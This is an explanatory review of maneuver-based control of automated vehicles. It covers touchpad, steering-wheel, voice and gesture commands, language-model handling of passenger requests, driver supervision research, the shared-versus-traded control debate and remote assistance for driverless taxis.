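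Participants in the third study rated pieDrive as more distracting than the wheel and pedals, although TU Darmstadt describes it as allowing "distraction-free" commands. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how much it distracted them from traffic at 3.3 after the first drive and 3.0 after the last, compared with 1.9 and 2.1 for the wheel and pedals.

Franz did not measure workload in any of the three studies. His participants were mostly in their twenties, and his simulated head-up display lined up with the road more reliably than a real one would. He also warns that vibration in a real car could lift a driver's finger off the touchpad and trigger a command by accident. More importantly for today's cars, he compared pieDrive with ordinary driving but not with a lane change started by the indicator lever, so it remains unknown whether an armrest touchpad is any better than the lever on a motorway.

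### Gestures on the steering wheel

In the Vorreiter project, drivers gave commands through gestures on the steering wheel, where their hands already were. Herzberger and colleagues tested two sets of gestures on a touch-sensitive wheel with lights along its rim. Drivers pushed or twisted the wheel in one set and stroked its surface in the other. Twenty-six people aged 19 to 64 used both sets in a fixed simulator, at SAE Level 2 and at a combined Level 3/4, and also drove manually. The route included T-junctions, a motorway with an entrance and exit, a construction site and a parking lot. Participants tried each system first without any explanation and again after one. Each session lasted about four hours.

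In every condition, drivers handled more than three quarters of the situations as intended, though sometimes only after several attempts. When the system got a gesture wrong, it usually ignored or refused a possible maneuver, which is the safer mistake. The exception was stroking forward or backward at Level 2, where the system fairly often acted on unintended gestures or chose a different maneuver from the one intended.

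At Level 2, drivers had to keep at least one hand on the wheel, and the software could mistake that hand for part of a two-handed stroke. With pushing and twisting, the problem at Level 2 was that the wheel was still connected to the steering, so a twist too gentle to count as a command slowly steered the car into the next lane without the automation's planning. At Level 3/4, turning the wheel no longer steered the car directly, and participants preferred pushing and twisting to manual driving. Herzberger and colleagues report preferences and recognition errors but not workload or input times. They want a test in real traffic because a static simulator gives no feel of the road. They mention that Honda has shown a similar concept at a trade fair.

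Using the steering wheel for both steering and maneuver commands is therefore a questionable choice in the cars that most need driver supervision. It works better once the driver no longer has to steer, but by then the driver may not be holding the wheel.

### Passengers who step in now and then

People seem to want maneuver commands mainly for times when they would rather not drive. Franz summarizes focus groups and an online survey of 118 people, in which participants said they would use Conduct-by-Wire on routine trips and when tired or distracted. A driverless car would suit those times better, though its passengers may still want to influence how it drives.

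In *Maneuver-based Driving for Intervention in Autonomous Cars*, Detjen, Geisler and Schneegass (2019) give two examples of why a passenger might intervene: to overtake a truck that blocks the view, or to leave the road for a meal. They ask how the car should show which interventions are possible, how the passenger should enter one, and what the car should tell the passenger about its current and coming maneuvers. For the first question, they suggest marking the options on the windshield, and for the third, showing a list of upcoming maneuvers.

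For the second question, they suggest speech and mid-air gestures, since a passenger may have turned the seat around or leaned back with a laptop. Detjen, Faltaous and colleagues (2019), in *User-Defined Voice and Mid-Air Gesture Commands*, asked people to invent the commands. Twenty participants sat in a parked Tesla and watched an eight-minute video of an automated drive on a screen in front of the car. Whenever a maneuver began, a symbol appeared for ten seconds, and participants responded with whatever word or gesture seemed right. Each participant did one run with speech and one with gestures.

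Agreement among participants varied a lot. The researchers measured it by taking the share of participants who gave each response, squaring the shares and adding them up. The result is 1 if everyone responds alike and 0.5 if they split evenly between two responses. For speech, agreement was 1 for parking and 0.81 for turns, but only about 0.2 for lane changes, where commands ranged from "left lane" to "overtake left". The average over all maneuvers was 0.51 for speech and 0.40 for gestures.

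Spoken commands lasted 0.88 seconds on average and gestures 2.76 seconds. At 100 km/h, a passenger who decides 100 meters before a motorway exit to take it has 3.6 seconds for both the command and the car's response. A spoken command leaves the car 2.7 seconds to respond, while a gesture leaves it 0.8 seconds. But the two times are not quite comparable. For gestures, the researchers timed the participants' movements, and some people held a stop gesture until the car had stopped. For speech, they translated the German commands into English, had a computer read them out and timed the recordings, so the results don't include hesitation or slips of the tongue.

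Fourteen of the 20 participants preferred speech, which they rated 4.65 out of 6, against 3.3 for gestures. The study did not measure workload, and it cannot show how often a car would get the commands wrong, because no car was processing them. Detjen and colleagues conclude that speech should be the main way to choose a maneuver, with gestures for when people in the car are talking. *Maneuver-based Control Interventions During Automated Driving* (Detjen, Geisler and Schneegass, 2020) later added touch to the comparison.

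The second question therefore has a partial answer, but the first and third have answers only for people who face the road. The pie menu shows the available maneuvers and the red line shows that one is waiting, but neither helps a passenger who is looking at a laptop or out of the rear window.

The participants also exposed a weakness in the catalogue, because many said only "right" for both a right turn and a change to the right-hand lane. On a two-lane city street, a car in the left lane 80 meters before a junction could reasonably do either, and the pie menu has separate slices for the two because both can be available together. Detjen and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they argue that the ambiguity does no harm because the two maneuvers are never possible at the same moment and the car can tell from the situation which one is meant.

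### Ordinary sentences instead of a command list

In a conventional speech interface, the designer lists the phrases that count as each command. Detjen and colleagues' list covers 90 percent of what their participants said, so one phrase in ten has no effect. A language model doesn't need such a list because it can match wording the designer didn't anticipate to the closest maneuver.

It also lets people make more kinds of requests. They can describe a manner of driving ("gently, I get carsick"), give a reason ("I'm late for a meeting") or ask for a courtesy, such as letting a car merge. The Conduct-by-Wire catalogue has no command for any of these. In *Symbiotic AI*, Bovo, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) describe this as a general change in computing, from giving the machine explicit commands that it executes exactly to giving it goals and letting it work out the steps. They argue this without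 presenting data, and they don't explain how people would keep control while the machine works out the steps.

The car's abilities haven't grown to the same extent, so the system still has to translate free language into one of a few driving actions. The simplest way is to limit the language model's output to a very short list. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an assistant for a driverless taxi that turns every request into "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop". It always asks the passenger to confirm its interpretation before the taxi acts.

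*Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) presents a more ambitious system, Jev-AD, built on a commercial model called Jev. Jev takes a description and a question with fixed answers and returns a probability for each answer, rather than text, in about 0.13 seconds.

When a passenger makes a request, Jev first answers four questions. Does the passenger explicitly ask the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law? Is the request unrelated to driving? How aggressively should the car drive, from 0 (stop) to 4 (as fast as possible)? Which maneuver, if any, does the passenger ask for: stopping, changing lanes to the left or right, or letting another vehicle in? The software refuses the request if the probability of a yes to the first question is at least 0.8, and holds it for clarification if the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. It ignores requests that are probably unrelated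 to driving and accepts the rest.

Every half second, the car then chooses among up to five actions: keep going, speed up, slow down, or move one lane left or right. A second, much smaller language model predicts how the car and nearby vehicles would move over the next two seconds after each action. Ordinary code uses these predictions to calculate whether the car would collide and how close it would come. If two vehicles would be less than 1.5 seconds from a collision at their current speeds, the code labels the action dangerous. Jev receives these consequences in words, along with the passenger's request, and picks an action. The whole decision takes about a quarter of a second.

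In one scene from recorded traffic on a Californian motorway, a passenger asks to move left while another car is approaching in that lane at 18 m/s. When Jev received only a description of the scene, it moved over at once and collided 0.95 seconds later. When it also received the predicted consequences, it waited a second and a half and then changed lanes.

Qu and colleagues tested the system in 50 simulated merging scenes with two automated cars each. They ran every scene once with each of four requests and once with none, for a total of 500 drives of up to ten seconds. The collision rate was 26.0 percent without the predictions and 2.4 percent with them. In 500 drives through recorded traffic, it fell from 48.2 to 2.8 percent. In a separate test with 24 free-form commands, including some in Chinese and some phrased as negatives, the car did what the passenger wanted in 93 percent of trials.

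Most of the gain came from giving Jev the predicted consequences, regardless of how the software predicted them. When the software assumed that the surrounding vehicles would keep their speed and heading, the collision rate in the simulated scenes was 2.8 percent, almost as low as with the trained model.

These results are useful for comparing methods but far from good enough for a road. A collision rate of 2.4 percent means 12 collisions in less than an hour and a half of driving, though the merges were difficult. The safety rule is only an instruction to Jev, which followed it in 98.7 percent of the decisions where a safe action existed. A fixed check that blocks dangerous actions, like the UN distance formula, would prevent the remaining violations. The test used written requests and no passengers, so it couldn't measure mishearing. It didn't test clarification either, because the simulation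 treated every held request as refused.

### "Stop over there"

A request that specifies a place is harder than any of these. In "Stop over there", a 2017 study of pointing in automated cars by Robert Tscharn and colleagues, participants chose a maneuver by speech or touch and pointed to show where, for example to pick a parking space. According to Detjen and colleagues, speech was more natural, more intuitive and less stressful than touch.

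Suppose a passenger in a driverless car traveling at 50 km/h sees a free parking space 40 meters ahead and 4 meters to the right, points at it and says "stop over there". The first difficulty is that "stop" could mean parking, pausing at the curb to let someone out, or braking immediately because a child is about to run into the road. In Detjen and colleagues' list, "stop" covers both stopping at a line and pulling over. The passenger may also have been talking to someone else in the car.

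The meaning of "over there" depends on where the passenger is pointing. From the passenger's seat, the space is only about 6 degrees to the right of straight ahead. If the car's estimate of the arm's direction is off by 2 degrees either way, the target could be placed from 30 to 62 meters ahead, a range that would fit about five parked cars. The angle also changes as the car moves, so the software has to match the word "there" to the right moment of the gesture.

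Saying the sentence also takes about a second, which leaves the car 26 meters from the space. Stopping at the 2 m/s² that Franz treats as comfortable takes 48 meters, so the car would have to brake almost twice as hard to stop at the space. If the car asks a question first and the passenger needs three seconds to hear and answer it, the car will have passed the space by then, even if it brakes gently in the meantime.

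Asking the passenger doesn't help if the question leaves out the uncertain part. The taxi assistant that reduces every request to three instructions would ask whether the passenger wants it to stop. The passenger would say yes, but that answer wouldn't include where to stop. Jev-AD has the same limitation, because "stop" is one of its maneuvers but none of its actions has a location. Its simulated road has no shoulder, so when a passenger asks the car to pull over, it stops in its lane. Qu and colleagues count that as success, though on a real street the car would block traffic.

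The space might also be a bus stop or someone's driveway. Asking Jev's first question would not reveal this, because the passenger has not explicitly asked to break a law, so the car would need to check the place as well as the wording.

A better response to an unclear "stop" would be to slow down gently at once, show the planned stopping place on a display, and let the passenger correct it by voice or touch. If that space is already too close to stop in, the car can suggest the next legal one. An urgent "stop!" needs hard braking and no questions. The car may not be able to tell the two apart from the words alone, so a separate emergency button seems worth keeping even if all other commands are given by voice.

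## Attention and safety when people choose maneuvers instead of steering

A driver who commands maneuvers in a Level 2 car has to watch the road between commands, unlike a passenger in a driverless taxi, because the car may make a mistake at any time and the driver has to catch it. People may not keep watching when their hands and feet have so little to do. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman thought that leaving them the decisions would help. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a keynote talk at a symposium on automated vehicles, Norman (2014) welcomed fully automated cars but considered the years before they arrive dangerous, since drivers would have to watch automation that nearly always works.

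Norman argued that more than fifty years of research shows even highly trained people can't watch a process for long periods and then quickly take control of it. When something goes wrong in an airliner at cruising height, the crew may have several minutes to respond, and many crews practice emergencies in a simulator every six months. A driver has one or two seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h covers 28 to 56 meters. The driver has probably had no training since the license test. Better automation makes the watching harder because it leaves the driver less to do.

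Norman's remedy was to have people make high-level decisions all the time. The driver would say where to go, where to turn and how fast to travel, and the automation would work out when and how much to steer, brake and accelerate. This is maneuver-based control, though Norman didn't use the term. He expected a driver who kept giving guidance to know what the car was doing when something went wrong. The car would also have to keep the driver informed, especially when it neared the limits of its abilities, without sending so many signals that they became a nuisance.

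Norman's talk reports no experiment, and its argument depends on how often the driver has something to decide. In Schreiber's simulator test of Conduct-by-Wire, drivers commanded a lane change about once every 1.9 kilometers of motorway, or once every 67 seconds at 100 km/h. Entering a command takes about a second, and looking around and deciding takes longer, but the driver still spends much of each minute only monitoring. The argument is stronger in a city with frequent junctions.

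### What happens to people who supervise automation

De Winter and colleagues describe six pitfalls of automation: lost awareness, lost skill, uneven workload, riskier behavior, overreliance, and reluctance to use the automation at all. Researchers have studied these problems mostly in systems where the machine does the work and a person watches. Maneuver commands should reduce some but not all of them.

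Awareness of traffic means noticing what matters, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, a driver who sees that a parked car's front wheels are turned outward should expect it to pull out. Drivers who are supervising automation may take in too little of the scene to do this. But some studies found better awareness with automated driving when drivers had a reason to stay attentive, probably because the automation left them more capacity to look around. Choosing a maneuver could give drivers such a reason, at least for the part of the scene that matters to the choice. A driver who wants to overtake will check the left lane but may still miss a tire lying in their own.

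Drivers can also lose track of what the automation is doing and make a mode error, an action that would have been right if the machine had been in a different mode. Maneuver commands make new mode errors possible because a command can be waiting, active or expired. For example, a driver who has forgotten a waiting lane change will be surprised when the car moves over. In Franz's first study, drivers often misunderstood which maneuver was active.

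The evidence for lost skill is weaker than one might expect, and much of it is correlational. Short-haul pilots fly better by hand than long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, but the two groups also flew different aircraft. In a 1958 experiment, people learned to keep a model airplane level and pointed straight ahead despite disturbances. When they returned after one or two years, they performed worse for about fifteen minutes and then recovered. Drivers who have to take over need the skill within seconds. Someone who drives by maneuver commands still practices judging when to overtake, but their steering, which a takeover requires, gets worse from lack of practice.

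Supervision alternates between long stretches with little to do and sudden demands when the automation fails. The quiet stretches are tiring too. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) cites a study by Beggiato and colleagues in which people found Level 2 more exhausting than either manual driving or Level 3, because they had to supervise continuously. Maneuver commands would give drivers something to do during these periods, but entering them can distract drivers from the road. Altendorf and colleagues point out that a driver can't look at the navigation system and check the blind spot at the same time, and a touchscreen full of maneuver icons causes the same conflict.

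The remaining pitfalls concern how people use the automation. In one simulator study, drivers went faster with adaptive cruise control than without it. In another, drivers who had to take over braked later if the automation had always worked than if it had worked only half the time. Other drivers distrust the automation and switch it off. Maneuver commands could easily lead to such distrust and disuse, because a car that rejects most lane-change commands on a busy road gives its driver a good reason to steer by hand.

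### Experiments with drivers who make the decisions

Some experiments have given people roughly the role that Norman proposed. In *Using gamification to motivate human cooperation in a lane-change scenario*, Lütteken, Zimmermann and Bengler (2016) simulated a car that steered and controlled its own speed on a motorway while the driver managed the lane changes. They made the task a game with partners, time scores and points that drivers could earn and spend. According to Cabrall and colleagues, the game made drivers more cooperative.

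All three researchers then took part in a larger study, *Carrot and stick* (Zimmermann, Schopf and colleagues, 2018). In its scenario, a car in the right lane is traveling at 33 m/s and catching up with a truck traveling at 22 m/s, while another car approaches in the left lane at 36 m/s. The driver on the right asks the driver on the left for a gap over a radio link. If the driver on the left agrees, their car opens one, which delays them by about a second. The driver on the right then decides whether to change lanes. If they do, their car completes the maneuver, which saves them 11 to 17 seconds. In one version of the game, the driver on the right gave up 4 to 12 points for this and the driver on the left earned 3 to 9.

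The researchers told their 39 participants to be fast. Without an incentive, drivers in the left lane accepted 67 percent of the requests. They accepted 87 percent with points and 86 percent when the display showed how cooperative drivers had been before. The acceptance rate was highest, at 97 percent, for requests from drivers marked as cooperative.

So people are willing to make such decisions, and rewards influence what they decide. But whether drivers agree to open a gap measures their cooperation, not their attention. The simulated car also drove hands-free between lane changes, and drivers could take their eyes off the road until the next one. Level 2 drivers have the harder job of watching the road all the time. Zimmermann and colleagues rightly claim only that such games "could help to mitigate automation effects". A game could also do harm at Level 2 if drivers watched their points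 instead of the traffic.

The Darmstadt tests of maneuver commands offer Norman little support. Schreiber's touchscreen drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Until they had some practice, Franz's drivers often missed a turn with pieDrive because they hadn't entered a command. This is a weakness of default maneuvers, since a car that follows the road by itself lets its driver pass a junction without thinking about it. The drivers who collided in Geyer's simulator had to confirm the car's proposal, but this didn't make them check it.

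Schreiber and Franz compared maneuver commands with manual driving. Norman's claim needs a comparison with people who only watch.

### Hancock's twelve pilots

A flight simulator experiment comes closer to that comparison. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) gave twelve professional pilots, whose experience ranged from just under 100 hours to 5,500, three tasks to do at once. They followed a path that a display drew in the sky. They watched five lights and four gauges and pressed a key whenever one left its normal state. They also searched the ground for targets, identified each as a cube, sphere or pyramid, and fired the matching weapon.

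Hancock automated only the targeting. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and selected the weapon, but the pilot had to check the choice and fire. With full automation, the computer also fired. Each pilot flew three four-minute manual trials and, in between, two six-minute automated trials, one partial and one full. To keep the pilots from ignoring the fully automated task, Hancock told them he would ask how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed. He also made the computer select the wrong weapon for the last target of each automated trial.

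With partial automation, where the pilots had to make the final decision, they responded to the lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds on average, compared with 3.81 seconds with full automation. This faster response on an unrelated monitoring task fits Norman's argument. The pilots followed the flight path less accurately than with full automation, but more accurately than when they did all the targeting by hand. Both differences between partial and full automation were only just statistically significant. Hancock admits that it is hard to say how much tracking error a half-second faster response is worth.

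Hancock had expected the pilots to find full automation more stressful, since they were responsible for shots they couldn't control, but their workload ratings didn't differ. They also noticed nearly all of the computer's errors. However, the six-minute trials gave them little time to become careless, especially with a question coming at the end. Hancock names the short trials and the small number of pilots as limitations.

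The more important limitation for maneuver commands is that the pilots approved a choice the computer had already made. The nearest equivalent on the road is a car that proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it. A driver who commands the maneuver has to notice a slow truck first, which may require more attention than approving a suggestion, but Hancock didn't test this.

### Six ways to keep a driver engaged

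Giving people decisions is one of many remedies that researchers have suggested. Cabrall and colleagues sort them into six groups:

- **Avoid the role:** Don't ask drivers to supervise at all, for example by skipping Level 2.
- **Reduce it:** Automate for shorter periods or in fewer situations.
- **Change how it feels:** Share control with the driver, or make the automation seem less capable than it is.
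- **Train and reward:** Select suitable people, teach them to supervise, or turn the task into a game.
- **Support the driver's thinking:** Make the state and limits of the automation easy to understand.
- **Use the surroundings:** Relate information to the road and the task at hand.

They then checked which of these appeared in influential automation research from many fields. About 70 percent or more of the studies recommended supporting people's thinking or using the surroundings. Around half recommended reducing the role or training and rewarding people. Fewer than 20 percent recommended changing how the role feels, and fewer than 5 percent recommended avoiding it.

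These figures don't measure how well the remedies work. There is a strong argument for the least popular one, because people's difficulty with monitoring is among the oldest findings in the field. Norman Mackworth reported in 1948 that people watching for rare signals, as wartime radar operators did, detected fewer of them over time, even when they wanted to do well. Seventy years later, Banks and colleagues analyzed videos of people using Tesla's Autopilot on the road and saw signs of complacency. They suggested that a car should give its driver only two roles, driving and not driving.

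Some evidence also supports returning control to people from time to time. In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, operators monitored better after the system had temporarily returned control to them. Scallen and colleagues switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and people performed better with the shorter cycles but had to work harder. People who use maneuver commands never get the steering back, so we can't assume they would see these benefits. A designer could, however, combine the commands with regular stretches of manual driving, which would also help with lost skill.

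Cabrall and colleagues list the lane-change experiment under training and rewards because it used points. Without the points, maneuver commands would fit best under reducing the automation's role, since they take the choice of maneuver away from it.

### The horse metaphor and H-Mode

A rival design has the person keep a hand on the controls. *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003) introduces it by comparing a cyclist with a horse rider. A cyclist crossing a crowded park can't read a map while steering, but a rider can, because the horse avoids trees and people by itself. The rider feels what the horse is doing through the reins and saddle. If the horse is unsure of the way, it slows down and tries to involve the rider.

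A rider on a tight rein controls the horse closely, as in dressage. On a loose rein, the horse has more freedom and the rider can do something else, such as roping cattle, but still feels the horse move and can correct it. There may be a continuous range between the two. Flemisch and colleagues warn that riding takes a lot of training and that even routine rides require vigilance.

Engineers at NASA and the German Aerospace Center turned the metaphor into a control system called H-Mode. In *Application of the H-Mode, a Design and Interaction Concept*, Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues explain how it would work in an aircraft. The pilot holds a stick that the automation can also move. On a tight rein, the pilot flies, and the automation pushes the stick toward safety only if it detects a serious conflict, such as another aircraft in the way. The pilot can push back. On a loose rein, the automation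 carries out a defined task, such as following a route or landing. The pilot can rest a hand on the stick to feel what the automation is doing, or press lightly on the speed lever to change the distance to the aircraft ahead.

Handing over to the automation works much like a maneuver command. To enter a holding pattern (the loop aircraft fly while waiting), the pilot steers toward a marker on the display at the desired height. The automation highlights the pattern to show that it can fly it, and takes over when the pilot signals "yes". A firm, sustained push on the stick returns control to the pilot.

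Goodrich and colleagues limited how far ahead the pilot can program the aircraft, so that the pilot has to act at regular intervals. At important points, the automation waits for confirmation. If the pilot doesn't confirm the landing at the height where the decision is due, the aircraft breaks off the approach. With Geyer's gates, the car similarly stops if nobody decides. Stopping or breaking off by default protects an inattentive person better than carrying on, but stopping on a motorway would be dangerous, so the car would need some other safe response there.

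The evidence for H-Mode in this account is slight. In a small usability study, people controlled a simulated vehicle that could only move along a line, and for part of the study a researcher stood in for the automation using a second, linked stick. Participants found most of the signals intuitive. Goodrich and colleagues were still planning an experiment to compare workload and awareness under H-Mode with those under ordinary automation.

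The horse and the sheepdog differ mainly in how the person finds out that something is wrong:

| | Rider on a tight rein | Rider on a loose rein | Shepherd with a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Constant and firm | Constant but light | None, only calls, whistles and gestures |
| Distance | On the animal | On the animal | Beside the dog or far across a field |
| What the person must keep doing | Guide the movement | Feel for changes and correct them | Watch the dog and the sheep, and signal when something should change |
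| How a problem becomes noticeable | By touch | By touch | By sight or sound |
| Closest equivalent in a vehicle | Shared steering | Automated tasks in H-Mode | Maneuver commands |

A rider who is looking at a map can still feel the horse hesitate, but a shepherd who looks away misses what the dog is doing. A driver who gives maneuver commands is in between, because they can feel the car brake or turn, but only once it has begun. Through a force on the steering wheel, a driver can feel what the automation is about to do. A shepherd can direct a sheepdog from far away, but that advantage is of no use to someone in the driver's seat.

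### Abbink against de Winter

For about ten years, three Dutch researchers debated in front of their students whether drivers and automation should share control or trade it. David Abbink argued for haptic shared control, Joost de Winter argued for traded control, and Bastiaan Petermeijer tried to reconcile the two positions. De Winter and colleagues published the arguments in 2022.

Abbink blames the pitfalls on traded control rather than on automation itself. He argues that forces on the steering wheel let drivers feel what the automation is about to do and where its limits are, stay in practice, and correct it without switching it off. He accepts that traded control works in aviation, where trained pilots follow strict procedures and usually have time to react. He would use it in cars only when the automation is reliable enough for the manufacturer to take responsibility.

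His most striking evidence is a 2008 experiment in which the sensors of a simulated car failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who shared the steering stayed in their lane, but all the drivers whose car had been steering itself went off the road.

A rough calculation shows why. If a car goes straight where the road curves with radius R, it is about s²/2R off its path after s meters. In a curve with a radius of 500 meters, a car with 70 centimeters of room on each side reaches the edge of its lane after about 26 meters, which takes less than a second at 100 km/h. Having commanded a lane change half a minute earlier doesn't help the driver react in time, because they aren't steering and the car gives no sign that anything is wrong. This finding therefore applies to maneuver commands too, and it counts against them.

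De Winter replies that such a failure at such a moment is very rare, and that engineers investigate failures and remove the causes. He also finds the everyday benefits of shared steering small. On a narrow road in a simulator, drivers were on average 7.4 centimeters from the center of the lane with shared steering and 8.7 centimeters without it. But they drove faster with it, at 113.3 km/h compared with 105.7. Since braking distance grows with the square of speed, the faster cars would need about 15 percent more distance to brake. In the same study, drivers didn't speed up if the forces on the wheel faded above a certain speed.

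These speeds don't carry over directly to maneuver commands, because the driver sets a desired speed and the car could enforce a limit more easily. Drivers who feel safer might instead choose the shortest time gap or overtake more. Schreiber's participants changed lanes less often than when they drove by hand, though that was one simulator test with an unfamiliar system.

De Winter's next objection is that driver and automation can pull in different directions. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give a simple formula for combining their steering:

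u_s = λ · u_h + (1 − λ) · u_c

Here u_h is the driver's input, u_c is the automation's input, u_s is what the vehicle receives, and λ is the driver's share, from 0 to 1. Suppose the driver turns the wheel 10 degrees to change lanes, the automation's input is 0 degrees to stay in the lane, and λ is 0.5. The car then receives 5 degrees, which matches neither input. With haptic shared control, the steering wheel stays connected to the front wheels, so the driver feels the disagreement as a force and has to push against it. Many drivers dislike this. In a study of cars already on the market, drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance, which applies such forces, less than adaptive cruise control.

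Maneuver commands avoid much of this conflict because the automation doesn't have to infer the driver's intention. Wang and colleagues describe giving the automation a task as a different level of cooperation from mixing steering inputs. A car could use both, with the driver commanding a lane change and then keeping a hand on the wheel to feel the car carry it out. The driver and the automation could still differ on whether the gap was large enough, but they would have the same target lane.

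### The estimate of 10, 55 and 228 collisions

De Winter bases his strongest argument on a simulator experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues. The automation usually steered around a pedestrian, but in some runs the researchers made it steer into oncoming traffic. From the results, de Winter estimates how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99 percent of them and into oncoming traffic in the rest. He expects 10 collisions if the automation steers alone, 55 if it shares the steering with the driver and applies strong forces, and 228 if it shares the steering and applies weak forces.

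The 10 collisions are the cases in which the automation is wrong, since the experiment disconnected the steering wheel and the driver could not correct it. With shared steering, at least 45 of the 55 collisions and 218 of the 228 must happen when the automation is right, because avoiding the pedestrian still depends partly on the driver. De Winter adds that the automation alone would do better than shared steering even if it failed in a quarter of emergencies.

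However, he assumed the 99 percent figure rather than measuring it, and he counts only real emergencies. A car that sometimes mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian will swerve when there is no danger, and a driver with a disconnected wheel could not stop it. Counting such false alarms could change the comparison a great deal, because ordinary driving is much more common than emergencies.

Abbink would leave emergency systems out of the debate because they act only at the last moment and do things no driver could do in time. De Winter objects that this excludes the best examples of traded control. The disagreement hardly matters for maneuver commands, because nobody can select a maneuver quickly enough when a pedestrian steps into the road. The car has to act without waiting for a command, as Conduct-by-Wire does with emergency braking.

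### Petermeijer's answer, and driverless cars since 2022

Petermeijer criticizes both sides. He says there is little evidence that physically engaged drivers also stay mentally engaged, so someone with their hands on the wheel may still be daydreaming. He also rejects de Winter's argument that human error causes nearly all accidents, because the law makes drivers responsible for whatever a properly working car does.

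In a test-track experiment he describes, the automation guided a car very close past a parked one. With traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. With shared control, they could steer further away without switching it off, but had to push against its forces. Drivers preferred shared control, although both could be annoying.

He argues that the right choice depends on how complex the surroundings are for the automation. Traded control suits simple, well-structured roads, where the car can alert the driver early to take over or bring itself to safety. In more complex traffic, where the automation may fail at short notice, he recommends shared control, or traded control with the driver's hands close to the wheel. In the most complex traffic, such as a busy city center, he expects people to drive by hand. He presents this as a hypothesis, and the boundaries will move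 as automation improves.

This is a problem for Norman's proposal. Maneuver commands keep drivers busiest in cities, where they have a junction to think about every few hundred meters. But by Petermeijer's reasoning, cities are also where a supervising driver most needs to be ready to steer. On a motorway, the automation works better, but the driver has less to decide. A system for city streets would probably need both maneuver commands and some physical contact with the steering.

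Some of the debate's claims about driverless cars are now out of date. In 2022, Abbink described the cars as limited to less congested parts of some major cities and argued that elsewhere only test drivers kept them safe. Taxis with nobody behind the wheel now carry passengers in several cities. De Winter's expectation that automation would keep spreading was more accurate. But these taxis avoid the pitfalls of supervision because they have no supervising driver, and Abbink had already accepted traded control when the company takes responsibility.

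His warning still applies to cars that drivers have to supervise, as the overly tight lane changes in the 2025 Nashville tests show. Regulators don't assume these drivers will always be alert, since the 2026 amendments to the UN regulation on driver assistance also deal with drivers who stop paying attention during a maneuver.

De Winter and colleagues name maneuver-based control as a further option, but they don't test it. Petermeijer advises comparing shared and traded control by giving everyone the same automation and changing only what the driver does. That design would also work well here. One group would watch the car drive, another would command its maneuvers and a third would share the steering. The sensors should fail between two commands, when the drivers commanding maneuvers have nothing to decide.

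## Directing a distant vehicle or many machines at once

Unlike a driver who commands maneuvers from inside the car, a person in a distant control room can't feel the car brake or grab its steering wheel, and may have other vehicles to look after. High-level commands are often the only practical way for a remote operator to direct a vehicle, because steering works only with very little delay and takes nearly all of a person's attention.

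Camera images take time to reach the control room, and the operator's commands take time to get back. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on an American inquiry into seven driverless-vehicle companies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 50 km/h covers 4.2 meters in that time. As with Sheridan's distant mechanical arms, a late instruction does less harm than a late steering correction. "Go around the truck on the left" is still correct half a second later, especially if the car is stopped.

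A person's attention limits how many vehicles they can direct. They can steer only one at a time, but while a vehicle carries out a maneuver or drives to a destination, they can attend to others.

### How a driverless taxi gets help

In remote assistance, a distant person advises or instructs a driverless vehicle without steering it. California's rules, updated in April 2026, distinguish this from remote driving. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a remote driver performs part or all of the driving in real time, while a remote assistant gives information or advice when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot handle.

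Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the rules, the assistant may also give the vehicle "revised goals and/or tasks". The draft counts planning maneuvers as part of driving. Occasionally suggesting a lane change seems to be assistance, but someone who chose every maneuver in real time, as a Conduct-by-Wire driver does, might count as a remote driver.

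At most companies, the vehicle sends the request for help. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says its agents do not watch particular cars. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, which software assigns to a free agent certified for that type of question. The agent looks at the scene, replies, usually within seconds, and returns to the pool. Meanwhile, the car keeps working on the problem, and Waymo says its cars solve most such problems before the agent answers.

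The companies described what their staff can do in letters to Senator Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora operates driverless trucks, and its staff can only give advice. If nobody responds to a truck, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, it should make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway. Some of the other companies allow more:

| Company | What the distant person can do | Direct control |
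|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give advice, for example about an unusual road closure | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one that the car proposes outside its pre-approved behavior | None |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | None |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | None |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path around an obstacle | Only a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, so far unused outside training |
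| Tesla | Change the path, destination or a waypoint, or nudge the car a short way forward or back | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph |

Motional's staff come closest to giving maneuver commands. According to Motional's letter, an agent can request two lane changes in a row to take the car around traffic blocking a pickup area. The car checks its surroundings at the moment of each maneuver and does not proceed if it detects an object in the way. In a similar example from Waymo, a car waited before following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

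Remote assistance differs from maneuver-based control mainly in who takes the initiative. A driver commands a lane change when they want one, whereas a remote assistant mostly waits for a question. The vehicle resembles the dog that would not leave a trapped sheep until its handler came to look. Sometimes the assistant does take the initiative. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that after a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the curb.

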